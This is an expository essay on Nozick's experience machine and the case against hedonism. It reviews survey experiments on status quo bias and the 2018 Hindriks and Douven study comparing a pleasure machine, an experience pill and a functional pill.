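# The experience pill and the functional pill: testing Nozick's experience machine

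## Nozick's experience machine and the argument against hedonism, 1974 to 1989

In 2018 the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about three offers: a machine that would make nearly all their experiences pleasant for the rest of their lives, a daily pill that would do the same, and a pill that would improve their overall functioning. Philosophers had long assumed that people would turn the machine down, and had taken the refusal as evidence that a good life requires more than pleasant experience. A pill is less drastic and leaves the person in the ordinary world, so comparing the answers can help show what people dislike about the machine.

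The American philosopher Robert Nozick invented the machine in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, and returned to it in *The Examined Life* in 1989. Philosophers usually use it to argue against hedonism, a theory of well-being.

Well-being is how good a life is for the person who lives it. This is different from how morally good the life is, since someone who wears herself out nursing strangers may live admirably but be miserable. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. Hawkins (2016) explains in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that a hedonist can therefore rank lives by the total pleasure in each minus the total pain.

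Philosophical hedonism does not recommend the quick, selfish enjoyment that the word "hedonist" suggests in everyday speech. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, points out that the theory is neutral about where pleasure comes from, so ascetic spiritual practice is as good a source as any if it produces pleasure. A hedonist about well-being also need not believe that only pleasure and pain motivate people. People can want things that do them no good, and this possibility creates considerable difficulty for the argument from the experience machine.

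Hedonism is attractive because many people feel that something with no effect on a person's experiences does not "touch" her, as Bramble (2016) puts it in *The Experience Machine*, in the way a benefit or a harm must. The same thought supports any mental state theory, on which only how experiences feel from the inside affects well-being. Mental state theorists can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves a life, but only because of the experiences it brings. Buscicchi illustrates the view with the astronomer Ptolemy, who spent much of his life on the theory that the Earth stands at the centre of the universe. If he died delighted with his work, some 1,400 years before Copernicus published the rival theory, then on a mental state theory his mistake did not make his life any worse.

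Critics of hedonism before Nozick mostly argued about which mental states are worth having. Hawkins recalls that Sigmund Freud, in his last illness, chose to think in torment rather than take drugs that dulled his mind. If that choice was good for him, pleasure is not the only valuable mental state, but the clear thinking he chose is also a mental state. Nozick's objection goes further because his machine can supply any mental state, including clear thought.

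### The machine in 1974 and in 1989

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate the user's brain so that she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while her body floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick asks whether to plug in for life, with breaks to choose new experiences. The user picks two years of experiences from a large library drawn from other people's lives, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. Later summaries, including Buscicchi's, describe this less accurately as plugging in for two years. The breaks distracted some people in a later survey, who refused the machine because coming out every two years would be depressing, a reasonable worry about pleasure that is unrelated to the value of reality.

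The 1989 version has no compulsory breaks. The user may program a day, a week or a whole life, but the question is whether to enter for the rest of her life. She will not remember choosing to enter, so the knowledge that a machine produces her pleasures cannot spoil them. She can also add some uncertainty with an optional random device.

Nozick adds several stipulations to exclude other considerations. While in the tank, the user believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them, and Nozick asks the reader to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. In the 1989 version, the providers are friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy. The machine works as described, and Nozick thinks that asking whether anyone could build it misses the point. He also sets aside whether people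 can know that they are not already plugged in, and whether the machine's experiences make up a real world of their own.

In the 1989 text, Nozick also asks whether a life plugged into the machine would be the very best life, or tied for best, as it should be if only how experiences feel from the inside matters. He does not deny that it would be better than a life of torture. He also does not object to a temporary visit, which might teach the user something or give acceptable pleasures in limited doses. Hawkins thinks readers often forget that the question is about the best life. When her students object that the machine might be a fine option for a homeless orphan with no prospects, she replies that an opponent of hedonism can agree, since he only has to hold that the machine life is not the best one.

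### Why refuse?

In 1974 Nozick gave three reasons not to plug in. First, people want to do certain things, and not just to have the experience of doing them. Often they want the experience only because they first want to do the thing, though Nozick leaves open why they want to do it. Second, people want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody who has floated in the tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. Nozick calls such a person "an indeterminate blob" and describes plugging in as a kind of suicide. Third, the machine confines its user to a world that people have made, with no access to any deeper reality, though it can simulate the feeling of access. Nozick adds that some people regard psychoactive drugs as small local experience machines, while others see them as a route to the reality that the machine shuts out, a remark of some interest in relation to the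 pills of 2018.

He then imagines two more machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would turn the user into any sort of person she wished to be, and a result machine would produce any result she would have produced in the world. He thinks people would still hold back from using them, because the machines live their lives for them. He concludes that people perhaps want to live their own lives in contact with reality, and so to actually do, be and perceive things, whereas the user of the experience machine only has the experience of doing so.

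The 1989 chapter gives an example that doesn't involve a machine. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children. He never finds out that critics and friends snicker at his work behind his back, that his wife has secret affairs, and that his children detest him. Few parents would wish such a life on a child, however good it felt. Nozick argues that the man wants to be loved, not merely to feel the pleasure of being loved, and that he feels this pleasure because he thinks he is loved. Nozick would still object to the machine if everyone floated in the same tank and shared one coordinated dream, though it might then be less objectionable.

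In these pages Nozick writes about happiness, which he treats mainly as something a person feels, so the deceived man is happy although his life lacks something important. Hindriks and Douven instead describe the thought experiment as support for the idea that happiness itself requires contact with reality, in which case the deceived man only seems happy. Most writers on hedonism avoid the ambiguity by using the term "well-being". The distinction between happiness and well-being matters because someone can think that the man is perfectly happy but that his life is going badly for him, and a question about happiness alone would miss the second opinion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, experiments suggest that laypeople's notion of happiness is partly evaluative and that they do not sharply separate well-being from morality. A participant who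 calls the user of the machine unhappy may therefore be expressing disapproval.

### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

Bramble reduces the objection to two premises. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person; plugging in would not be best; so hedonism is false. The dispute is over how anyone knows that plugging in would not be best. Dan Weijers and Vanessa Schouten, whose 2013 analysis Buscicchi follows, distinguish two ways of getting there from people's choices. One is deductive:

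1. As far as the inside of experience goes, a life in the machine would be much better than a life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, prefer reality to the machine.
3. If they do, then reality matters in itself to the vast majority of reasonable people.
4. So reality matters in itself to them.
5. Whatever matters in itself to the vast majority of reasonable people is good in itself for a person.
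6. So reality is good in itself for a person.
7. If hedonism is true, only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain is bad.
8. So hedonism is false.

The problem is step 5, which infers what is good for people from what they care about. People can care about the wrong things, even when nearly everyone agrees. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't is not necessarily mistaken. As laid out here, the argument is valid but has a false premise, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it invalid.

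The other version replaces the deduction with an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning by which a doctor goes from symptoms to a disease:

1. As far as the inside of experience goes, a life in the machine would be much better than a life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, prefer reality to the machine.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters in itself to them.
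4. So it is reasonable to believe that it does.
5. The best explanation of why reality matters in itself to them is that reality is good in itself for a person.
6. So it is reasonable to believe that reality is good in itself for a person.
7. If hedonism is true, only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain is bad.
8. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

This is the more plausible argument, and also the more exposed one, because a better explanation of the refusals would undo it.

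It is doubtful that Nozick himself argued in either way. In the 1974 text he does reason from choice to what matters, saying that people learn that something besides experience matters to them by imagining the machine and realising that they would not use it. Fred Feldman, a defender of hedonism, objects that the passage never mentions well-being or value and makes only a psychological point about what people care about. Bramble answers him from the later book, where Nozick calls the choice "a question of value". In the same chapter Nozick denies that the machine's defect is its failure to give people what they desire. He writes that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it is important. On Bramble's reading, Nozick asks about plugging in only to prompt the reader to see that the machine life would not be best, and offers no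 further argument for that.

Philosophers generally accepted the objection, whatever its exact form. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists twenty-eight entries for authors who stated or implied that the thought experiment decisively refutes hedonism or mental state theories in general.

### What a survey can test

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in the slides of a talk, single out two steps of the best-explanation argument that are claims about what people are like. The first is that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine, and the second is that they do so because reality matters to them in itself.

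Philosophers long treated it as common knowledge, based on classroom discussions, that most people would refuse to plug into the experience machine. In 2016 Hawkins wrote that, as far as she knew, nobody had tested this claim rigorously, although Weijers had published a survey using Nozick's scenario in 2013. Most participants in that survey and in later studies did refuse. It is less clear how large a majority the argument needs. Weijers and Nicholls call the "vast majority" standard arbitrary but useful.

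The claim about people's reasons is much harder to establish. Someone might refuse because she fears that the machine will break down, whatever the scenario promises, or because the idea of the tank disgusts her. She might also have sound reasons that have nothing to do with her own good. Hawkins says that she herself would refuse because she would never again know what happened to the people she loves, and an assurance that they would be all right would comfort her little. She suspects that she would want to know even if knowing did her no good. If many people refuse for reasons like hers, hedonism could be true even though most people would stay out of the machine. To discount such refusals, one would have to know which desires concern a person's own well-being. Hawkins argues that this already requires a theory of well-being, which is what is in dispute.

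Instead of asking people whether they would plug in, Bramble would ask whether plugging in seems best for someone, given that the machine never fails. He says most people who consider that question answer no. But this is also a claim about what most people think, and he grants that fear or moral disapproval might affect this judgement just as it affects the choice to plug in.

A survey of choices cannot show whether what matters to people is also good for them. Roger Crisp, a philosopher sympathetic to hedonism, has suggested that early humans who cared about honesty and real accomplishment left more descendants. If that fully explains why people care about contact with reality, they would care about it whether or not it made their lives better. Experimenters can still learn something about people's reasons for refusing the machine without a finished theory of well-being. They can change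 one feature of the offer, such as the tank or the life the person would leave behind, and see whether the refusals change.

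## Experiments on status quo bias, 1994 to 2017

In Nozick's scenario, the person offered the machine already lives in the real world, so accepting means giving up her home, her work and everyone she knows, as well as her contact with reality. Her refusal may show that she values reality, or only that she is attached to the life she has. To separate these motives, philosophers began asking people to imagine that they had been in the machine all along.

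Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes an experiment in which undergraduates received either a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, for filling out a survey. Only about 10% accepted a free swap, although about half should have received the gift they liked less. In another study, economists asked two groups of electricity customers, one with an expensive, reliable supply and one with a cheaper, less reliable supply, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination labelled as their present one, and only 6% wanted what the other group had. Weijers grants that both results have other possible explanations, but he finds the wider evidence for the bias extensive, including evidence that people weigh a loss about twice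 as heavily as an equal gain.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" in 2006 to detect the bias. Applying it to the machine means asking people to imagine they are already inside and to say whether they would leave. Someone who weighs only reality against the extra pleasure should choose the same one whether she starts outside the machine or inside it. If a person would neither enter nor leave, attachment to her present life may explain both answers.

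In 1994, Adam Kolber reversed Nozick's scenario by asking readers whether they would get off an experience machine they were already connected to, even though they would lose a good deal of pleasure. The trade between pleasure and reality is roughly the same as in Nozick's version, so people who refuse to plug in for the sake of reality should also choose to get off. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people seem unwilling to leave.

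Weijers tells a longer story, the "Trip to Reality". You learn at a conference that you live in a machine, and you take a pill to see the real world. It resembles the world you know but is a little duller. Nearly all your friends and family either do not exist there or are in machines of their own, and your real father is not the man you know as Dad. You must then choose whether to go back, with no memory of having left. Weijers found that far more people chose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, though he gives no counts. The story also gives you a reason to go back that has little to do with bias, because the people you love are in the machine.

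### De Brigard's vignettes

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, based a survey on the reversed machine, which he published in 2010. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that his participants were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy. They read a short scenario in which a stranger comes to the door on a Saturday morning and explains that their whole life has been the product of a machine meant for somebody else. In the passage quoted in the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), the stranger says that life's unpleasant moments prepared the way for greater pleasures, as a long queue does for a concert. Participants can go back to real life or stay connected, in which case the staff will erase their memory of the conversation.

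De Brigard varied what awaited people outside. By the account in Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, 24 students answered each version:

- In the negative version, the participant is really a prisoner in a maximum-security prison. Only 3 of 24 chose reality, or 13%.
- In the neutral version, De Brigard gave no description of real life, and 54% chose reality.
- In the positive version, the participant is really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, and 50% chose reality.

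The prison scenario produced the most lopsided result, but it is poor evidence of status quo bias because De Brigard both moved the starting point into the machine and made reality terrible. Someone who cares a great deal about contact with reality may still prefer a pleasant illusion to years in a cell, as a hedonist would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless gives 13% as the outcome of reversing the experience machine, without mentioning the prison.

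The Monaco scenario is a better test because life there is real and presumably very pleasant, which gives both hedonists and people who value reality a reason to leave. Yet half the participants stayed. Attachment to the familiar life explains this well, though some students may have doubted that a fortune would make them happier. The sample is also tiny, and with 12 of 24 participants choosing reality, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from roughly 30% to 70%.

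De Brigard did not test Nozick's own scenario, so the comparison has to use a later survey. Weijers gave that scenario to other students, and 66 of 79 (84%) chose reality. If the two groups were alike, with 84% refusing to enter and 46% refusing to leave for an undescribed reality, at least 30% would refuse both. That is a substantial minority, though far smaller than the minimum the prison figure would give. Weijers warns that nobody can say how much of the difference between the surveys comes from the participants and the conditions.

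Reversing the thought experiment also does not remove status quo bias. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversal makes life in the machine the status quo, so any bias favours staying inside. De Brigard's results can cast doubt on the usual interpretation of people's refusals to plug in, but they cannot show what people would choose without an attachment to either life.

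De Brigard also ran a second neutral version, in which he told participants that life outside was not at all like the one they had known. In this version, 59% chose to stay, compared with 46% when he had not described life outside. The difference is consistent with people disliking giving up a familiar life, though a larger change also carries more risk. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends the status quo explanation but now also names risk aversion.

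### Lost relationships and imagined choices

In a 2011 critique of these studies, Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's groups were too small, that all the participants were students, and that De Brigard had said too little about his procedure. He also noted that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everybody she knows, whereas Nozick never made clear whether a user of his machine could keep experiencing her existing relationships. A participant might therefore stay in the reversed machine for the sake of her friends, without any general preference for leaving things as they are.

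Smith ran his own surveys, with participants from two countries and a range of settings and demographic groups. In one version, a person who returned to reality would have to start again and form new relationships, and 71% chose to stay in the machine. In another, everything in the person's life, including the people, would be recreated outside the machine. Weijers accepts, based on Smith's results, that lost relationships may have significantly inflated the apparent status quo bias in De Brigard's study, but he thinks a non-negligible effect would remain. He also uses Smith's 71% to defend student samples, since it is fairly close to the 59% in De Brigard's second neutral version, and Smith's extra emphasis on starting anew could account for most of the gap.

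Weijers has another reply, which he gave to a similar objection to his Trip to Reality. If it is rational to stay in the machine for relationships that exist only there, then contact with reality cannot be as important as Nozick thought. This counts against Nozick but helps hedonists less than Weijers suggests. A woman who stays for her simulated husband, and would not trade him for an equally delightful simulated stranger, seems to care about more than how much pleasure she gets.

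In a later survey, Weijers measured how much relationships matter. He offered 140 Americans, recruited online, a permanent place in a machine that serves only one person, and 42% said that accepting would be best for themselves. He made the same offer to another 101 people but told them that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines and would be out of contact for good. In this group, 68% said they should accept. The 26-point difference suggests that many people who choose reality do so largely for the people in it. They may want those particular people, not just the feeling of their company, which the machine would have supplied in either case.

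Smith's most general objection would rule out all these surveys. He argued that a student surveyed in a lecture is not in the emotional state of someone facing the real decision, so her answer is weak evidence of what she would do. Weijers replied in *We can test the experience machine* (2012), and Smith answered that the wrong emotions make such tests almost worthless. But the surveys are meant to check judgements that philosophers had long used as evidence, and Nozick's readers don't face a real machine either. Smith would have a strong case if the aim were to predict behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a calm participant may be better placed than a frightened one to judge what is good for a person.

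### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers wanted to write a scenario that would not bias people towards either reality or the machine. He reported the results in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, which appeared online in 2013 and in print in 2014. On 15 August 2012 he handed out surveys in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student responded to one of seven scenarios. The philosophy and marketing students' answers did not differ significantly.

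Weijers also asked participants to explain their choices. Among the 66 who turned down Nozick's machine, he classed 34% of the explanations as imaginative resistance, by which he means failing to accept what a scenario stipulates. Some people worry, for example, that the machine will break down or that life inside will be predictable, although the scenario rules out both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* explains the term's use in the philosophy of fiction, where it covers the difficulty that otherwise capable readers have with certain things a story asks them to imagine, such as that a murder was regrettable only because it disturbed the murderer's sleep.

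Another 10% of the refusals showed what Weijers calls overactive imagination, adding or exaggerating features of the scenario. This category is more doubtful. Buscicchi reports that it included people who found the machine scary or unnatural, and the machine's artificiality is close to one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out. *Deconstructive Replication* (Weijers and Unger 2017), a talk on how to sort such answers, gives the example of a participant who objects to having electrodes in her brain. But the electrodes are in Nozick's own text, so she did not add them. The talk separates both kinds of answer from "reasonable resistance", such as not wanting to force one's family to plug in too.

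People can also make up reasons after the fact for a choice they made on instinct. Weijers concedes this, but replies that his participants' reasons match those philosophers had predicted. Even if one accepts the coding and excludes every refusal in the two suspect categories, about 37 refusals remain against the 13 people who chose the machine, so roughly three quarters of the remaining participants still prefer reality. The case against the usual reading of the refusals depends much more on what happened when Weijers changed the scenario.

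In the version that Weijers considers least biased, participants give advice about a stranger named Boris. Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine, and he must now choose reality or the machine for good. Participants imagine that they have tried such a machine themselves and found it vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. Boris will not remember choosing, will believe that he is in reality, and will live equally long either way. Weijers asks what would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside the effects on other people and assuming that the machine always works.

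Of the 77 people who answered, about 55% sent Boris to the machine, compared with the 16% who had accepted Nozick's offer for themselves. Weijers had found a similar result in 2011, when 75 of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. He concludes from the near-even split that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental state theories such as hedonism.

Weijers moved from Nozick's scenario to the Boris scenario in stages. According to his 2018 figures, removing distracting details while still asking people about themselves shifted the answers by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead shifted them by about 12 more, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality by another 12. Only the divided past directly balances the two starting points, although people are presumably less attached to a stranger's life than to their own. Weijers tentatively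 put the total effect of status quo bias at 25 points, and wondered whether most or all of that came from people wanting to keep their relationships. These figures suggest that the bias is an important part of the explanation for the change in answers, but not nearly all of it, as he had previously claimed.

Rowland raises a different objection to the Boris survey, arguing that a person can send Boris to the machine and still reject hedonism. Suppose the value of a life for Boris is the pleasure in it plus some amount, *r*, if he lives it in contact with reality. Hedonists hold that *r* is zero. Someone who chooses the machine shows only that she thinks the extra pleasure is worth more than *r*, and in Weijers's vignette the extra pleasure is vast. Rowland uses the name "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism" for the view that reality matters, but less than a large gain in pleasure, and thinks many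 people hold it. Rowland cites De Brigard's results, in which 87% of participants preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco. That pattern fits the view, but it also fits hedonism, since a hedonist would be keener to avoid prison than Monaco.

### Two lives that feel the same

One way to find out whether *r* is above zero is to take away the difference in pleasure. Eden Lin proposed this in *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016). He asks the reader to compare two people, A and B, whose lives are identical in experience from beginning to end. A lives in reality and B in an experience machine, and nobody cares about B or depends on him. Lin then argues:

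1. A's life is higher in well-being than B's.
2. If hedonism is true, A's life is not higher in well-being than B's.
3. So hedonism is false.

Neither A nor B has to give up a familiar life, so Lin thinks status quo bias cannot affect the comparison. He also avoids any claim about whether people would plug in or what they desire. His argument depends mainly on the first premise, which he supports by appealing to the reader's intuition. He claims only that the machine gives some reason to reject hedonism, not that it refutes it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer had already questioned intuitions of this kind. They argued that people may be responding to a moral difference between the two lives, since only a real life can do some good in the world.

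Rowland (now listed by the journal as Rach Cosker-Rowland) tested a comparison of this sort by rewriting the story of Boris. In this version, half of Boris's best experiences come from the machine and half from reality, and he will be equally happy and live equally long whichever he chooses. The machine is safe and will not malfunction. Boris cannot put off the decision, because he will die unless he picks one of the two lives. Of 81 participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 73 (90%) said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box by mistake or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

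Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a mistake serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the boxes, that only one of the 73 participants said the choice made no difference, and that most said reality matters in itself. This makes it unlikely that many of them were indifferent.

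Weijers and Nicholls raise an objection that does not depend on indifference. When two lives contain equal pleasure, reality is a "freebie", because a person can choose it without giving up any pleasure. Someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true, and gives a 5% chance to the view that contact with reality is worth *r*, should value that contact at 0.05 × *r*. This value is small but more than zero, so she should choose reality for Boris, just to be safe. In principle, then, all 73 participants could have been nearly convinced hedonists. Their written explanations suggest otherwise, since most did not describe reality as a precaution, but their choices alone do not show whether they firmly believed that reality matters or only slightly suspected that it does.

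The objection is stronger against Rowland's survey than against Lin's argument. Rowland asked what Boris should do, and a slight doubt about hedonism is enough to decide that. Lin asks which life is better, and someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should answer that the two lives are probably equally good, even if she would pick A's life for herself. Weijers and Nicholls reply that choosing a life and judging it to be better are nearly the same in most cases. Survey respondents may well treat them as the same, but a careful reader of Lin can distinguish them.

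Weijers and Nicholls propose restoring the trade-off by describing two people whose lives are very different from the participant's, one who spent a very happy life in a machine and one who spent a slightly happy life in reality. The participant would rate each life from 1 to 10. She could give both the same rating, and rating the real life higher would mean preferring it even though it was less happy. If the ratings favoured the machine, however, Rowland's earlier point would apply again, because participants might value reality but think the extra happiness outweighs it. Researchers would have to repeat the survey with smaller and smaller differences in happiness to find out how much happiness people would give up for a real life.

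## The 2018 study: a machine, an experience pill and a functional pill

Weijers, De Brigard and Rowland changed the starting point, the person choosing and the amount of pleasure at stake, but their participants always chose between reality and a machine. Participants who disliked the idea of a machine could avoid it only by choosing reality. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) still offered participants pleasure but changed the device that provided it.

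Hindriks is a professor of ethics and social and political philosophy at the University of Groningen, and Douven works at Sorbonne University. They wanted to find out whether people really refuse Nozick's offer, and how they respond to offers that are less artificial and less invasive or disruptive. They carried out the survey in 2016, according to Mousa's BBC Future article *'Experience machines'* (2024). Hindriks told Mousa that Nozick had only been "sharing his own intuition" about what people would do. He also called the machine "a rather extreme scenario", which is why he and Douven added two more realistic ones.

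### The four offers

The three-sentence machine vignette offers the participant a machine that will make her experiences almost exclusively pleasurable for the rest of her life. If she accepts, she will float permanently in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, without being aware of it.

The vignette for the experience pill has nearly the same wording. The pill also makes experiences almost exclusively pleasurable for life, but the participant has to take it every day, permanently. According to a note in brackets, the pill will not harm her long-term health.

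Hindriks and Douven also offered a machine that people could plug into to avoid a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences. Their last offer, the functional pill, improves a person's overall functioning. Mousa describes it as enhancing the user's capabilities but not her perception of reality.

| Offer | Share who would accept |
|---|---|
| Machine that gives pleasure | 29% |
| Machine that prevents misery | 26% |
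| Experience pill | 53% |
| Functional pill | 89% |

Mousa writes that about 70% of participants rejected the machine as Nozick originally described it. But the vignette is far shorter than either of Nozick's versions and omits some details that matter. The user does not choose her experiences, so she has no reason to expect a great novel or a close friendship, only pleasure of some kind. The vignette also omits Nozick's assurance that other people can plug in too. Both versions of the argument against hedonism rely on what people prefer when they ignore their responsibilities to others, but the vignette contains no instruction to ignore them. A father of small children might refuse for their sake, even if he thought the machine would be best for him.

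One advantage of the short version is that it drops the compulsory breaks in Nozick's 1974 version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 9% of those who refused in Weijers's survey objected to these breaks. Some of them might have accepted without the breaks, which could explain part of the difference between the 84% who refused in Weijers's survey and the 71% who refused in the 2018 study.

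### How precise the differences are

Neither Mousa nor the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the number of people behind each percentage, and the reliability of the differences depends on it. The calculation itself is simple. If different people answered each question, and each group had *n* members, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the observed difference by

1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*],

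where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares who accepted. The table gives the approximate results, in percentage points, for three possible group sizes.

| Comparison | Observed difference | 50 per group | 100 per group | 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience pill minus pleasure-giving machine | 24 | 5 to 43 | 11 to 37 | 15 to 33 |
| Functional pill minus experience pill | 36 | 20 to 52 | 24 to 48 | 28 to 44 |
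| Pleasure-giving machine minus misery-preventing machine | 3 | −14 to 20 | −9 to 15 | −6 to 12 |

With about 31 people in each group, the whole interval for the difference between the experience pill and the machine would be above zero. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the pill's greater popularity unless the groups were very small. The size of the difference is much less certain. With 50 people per group, the true difference could be anywhere from 5 to 43 points.

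Mousa's account doesn't make clear whether the same people considered several of the offers. If they did, the intervals would probably be narrower, since someone willing to enter the machine would probably also be willing to take the pill. But participants could then have compared the offers, and a daily pill may seem mild to someone who has just read about a tank and electrodes.

### A machine that prevents misery

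Hindriks and Douven found no significant difference between people's responses to a machine that gives pleasure and to one that prevents misery. Buscicchi takes this to disprove any effect of gain as opposed to loss. He wants to use De Brigard's prison vignette as a fair reversal of Nozick's scenario, but grants that the two differ, since leaving the machine for a prison means a great loss of pleasure and entering Nozick's machine means a great gain. If people respond in the same way whether a machine brings pleasure or spares them displeasure, he can set this difference aside and attribute the low preference for reality in the prison vignette to status quo bias.

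The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that people treat the two offers alike, because a small survey will usually miss a small difference. With 100 people in each group, the result would be compatible with a true difference of 15 points in favour of the pleasure-giving machine, or of 9 points in favour of the misery-preventing one. An observed difference of three points would be significant only with about 1,700 people per group. To exclude a true difference of more than ten points in either direction, the study would have needed about 310 people per group.

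A larger survey with the same result would still not show that avoiding misery and gaining pleasure count equally. A yes-or-no answer shows only whether an offer is good enough to accept. Suppose that 28% of people would enter either machine, and that the other 72% would never let anyone attach electrodes to their brains. Both machines would get 28%, even if everyone thought it twice as important to escape misery as to gain pleasure. The two offers may also improve a person's experience by different amounts, since one takes her from her ordinary life to almost constant pleasure and the other saves her from almost constant unpleasantness.

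The 26% is also surprising compared with De Brigard's result. About three quarters of participants refused the machine even when the alternative was a future of almost entirely unpleasant experiences, whereas nearly all of De Brigard's participants, who started inside the machine, preferred it to prison. Perhaps the starting point explains the difference, as Buscicchi would expect. But people can also picture a prison more easily than they can believe that their own future will be almost entirely unpleasant. Participants with reasonably good lives may have discounted the prediction and answered as if they were giving up the future they actually expected, which would be a case of imaginative resistance.

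### Why the experience pill is more popular

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two explanations for the rise from 29% to 53%. A pill is a more familiar way of changing how one feels and, more importantly, it leaves much of a person's relationship with reality intact. Someone who takes it can still go to work, raise her children and see her friends, and she perceives the world as before. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey cannot show which is more important, because the pill differs from the machine in both respects.

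The vignettes differ in other ways too. The user of the machine doesn't know that she is in a tank, so she has false beliefs about almost everything she seems to be doing, whereas someone taking a pill every day presumably knows that she is taking it. A participant might therefore refuse the machine because she hates the idea of being deceived, even if she doesn't object to artificial pleasure. Only the pill vignette includes the promise about long-term health, although people who consider the machine also worry about whether it is safe. Both offers are permanent, but a participant can easily imagine one day stopping the pill, while a user who doesn't know she is in a tank can't decide to leave it.

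Researchers could separate some of these influences with two more offers. One would be a pill that puts people into a pleasant dream for the rest of their lives, which uses a familiar method but removes contact with reality. The other would be a small machine, worn like a hearing aid, that makes ordinary life pleasant. If people care most about contact with reality, they should prefer the wearable machine by a wide margin. If they mainly dislike strange technology, the dream pill should do better.

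The result also leaves many refusals unexplained. Suppose the groups were alike and everyone who would enter the machine would also take the experience pill. Then 29% would accept both offers, 24% would accept only the pill, and 47% would refuse both. About two thirds of the people who refuse the machine would therefore refuse the pill as well. A wish to stay in the real world cannot be their whole reason, since the pill lets them stay there.

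Some participants may have thought of drugs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the pill's effect to that of amphetamines or cocaine, which can make experiences more pleasant, and contrasts it with LSD, which alters perception. Participants who made the same comparison may have worried about addiction despite a promise of no long-term harm to their health. Others may have agreed with the people Nozick mentions who regard psychoactive drugs as small local experience machines. For them, the pill would be a weaker version of the machine they had good reason to refuse, even though it involves no tank.

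### The functional pill

47% of participants refused the experience pill, which offered almost constant pleasure, but only 11% refused the functional pill, which offered better functioning. A general dislike of pills is therefore unlikely to explain most refusals of the experience pill. A preference for leaving everything as it is would not explain the difference either, because better functioning would also change people's lives, perhaps considerably. Status quo bias may still affect the answers about the machine, which would take away far more of a person's present life.

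A hedonist has good reason to take the functional pill, since a more capable person may earn more, suffer less and enjoy her days more. But these are indirect and uncertain ways to get pleasure, whereas the experience pill is supposed to give her almost nothing but pleasure for the rest of her life. If participants had cared only about their own pleasure and believed what they read, the experience pill should have been at least as popular as the other. Instead, its acceptance rate was 36 percentage points lower.

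This is evidence that many participants cared about something besides their own pleasure, though not necessarily about something that would make their own lives better. They may have wanted to function better partly for the sake of others, since a surgeon with steadier hands helps her patients and a more patient father is better for his children. Or they may have found self-improvement admirable and a life of chemical pleasure self-indulgent. Participants also compared each pill with going without it. The percentages show how many people found each offer acceptable, not how strongly they wanted it, so they do not establish how much pleasure anyone would give up for better functioning.

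Contact with reality does not explain very well why people respond differently to the two pills. Neither pill puts people in a tank or changes what they perceive. Someone on the experience pill still seems to do, be and perceive things in reality, which is most of what Nozick thought the machine lacked. Explaining why so many people still refuse this pill requires a broader idea of what can make a life less real.

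### Authenticity and happiness

For Hindriks and Douven, "authenticity" concerns the traits people have, what they do, and how genuine their experiences and their relations to the outside world are. They introduced the pill to reduce participants' concerns about authenticity, since a person on the pill, unlike one in the tank, really meets her friends and does her work.

Much of this is already in Nozick's three reasons for refusing the machine, and Buscicchi doubts that authenticity adds anything to the concept of reality. But the experience pill shows that someone can be in contact with reality without being fully authentic. A woman on the pill might listen to her brother describe a dull holiday and enjoy every minute. She is in contact with reality, because her brother is really there and she hears him correctly. But her enjoyment is less genuine than it would be if his story were interesting,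 because it comes from the pill and would be much the same whatever he talked about. The pill may also affect her traits, since it is unclear whether someone who feels pleasure in nearly every situation is really patient or cheerful by temperament.

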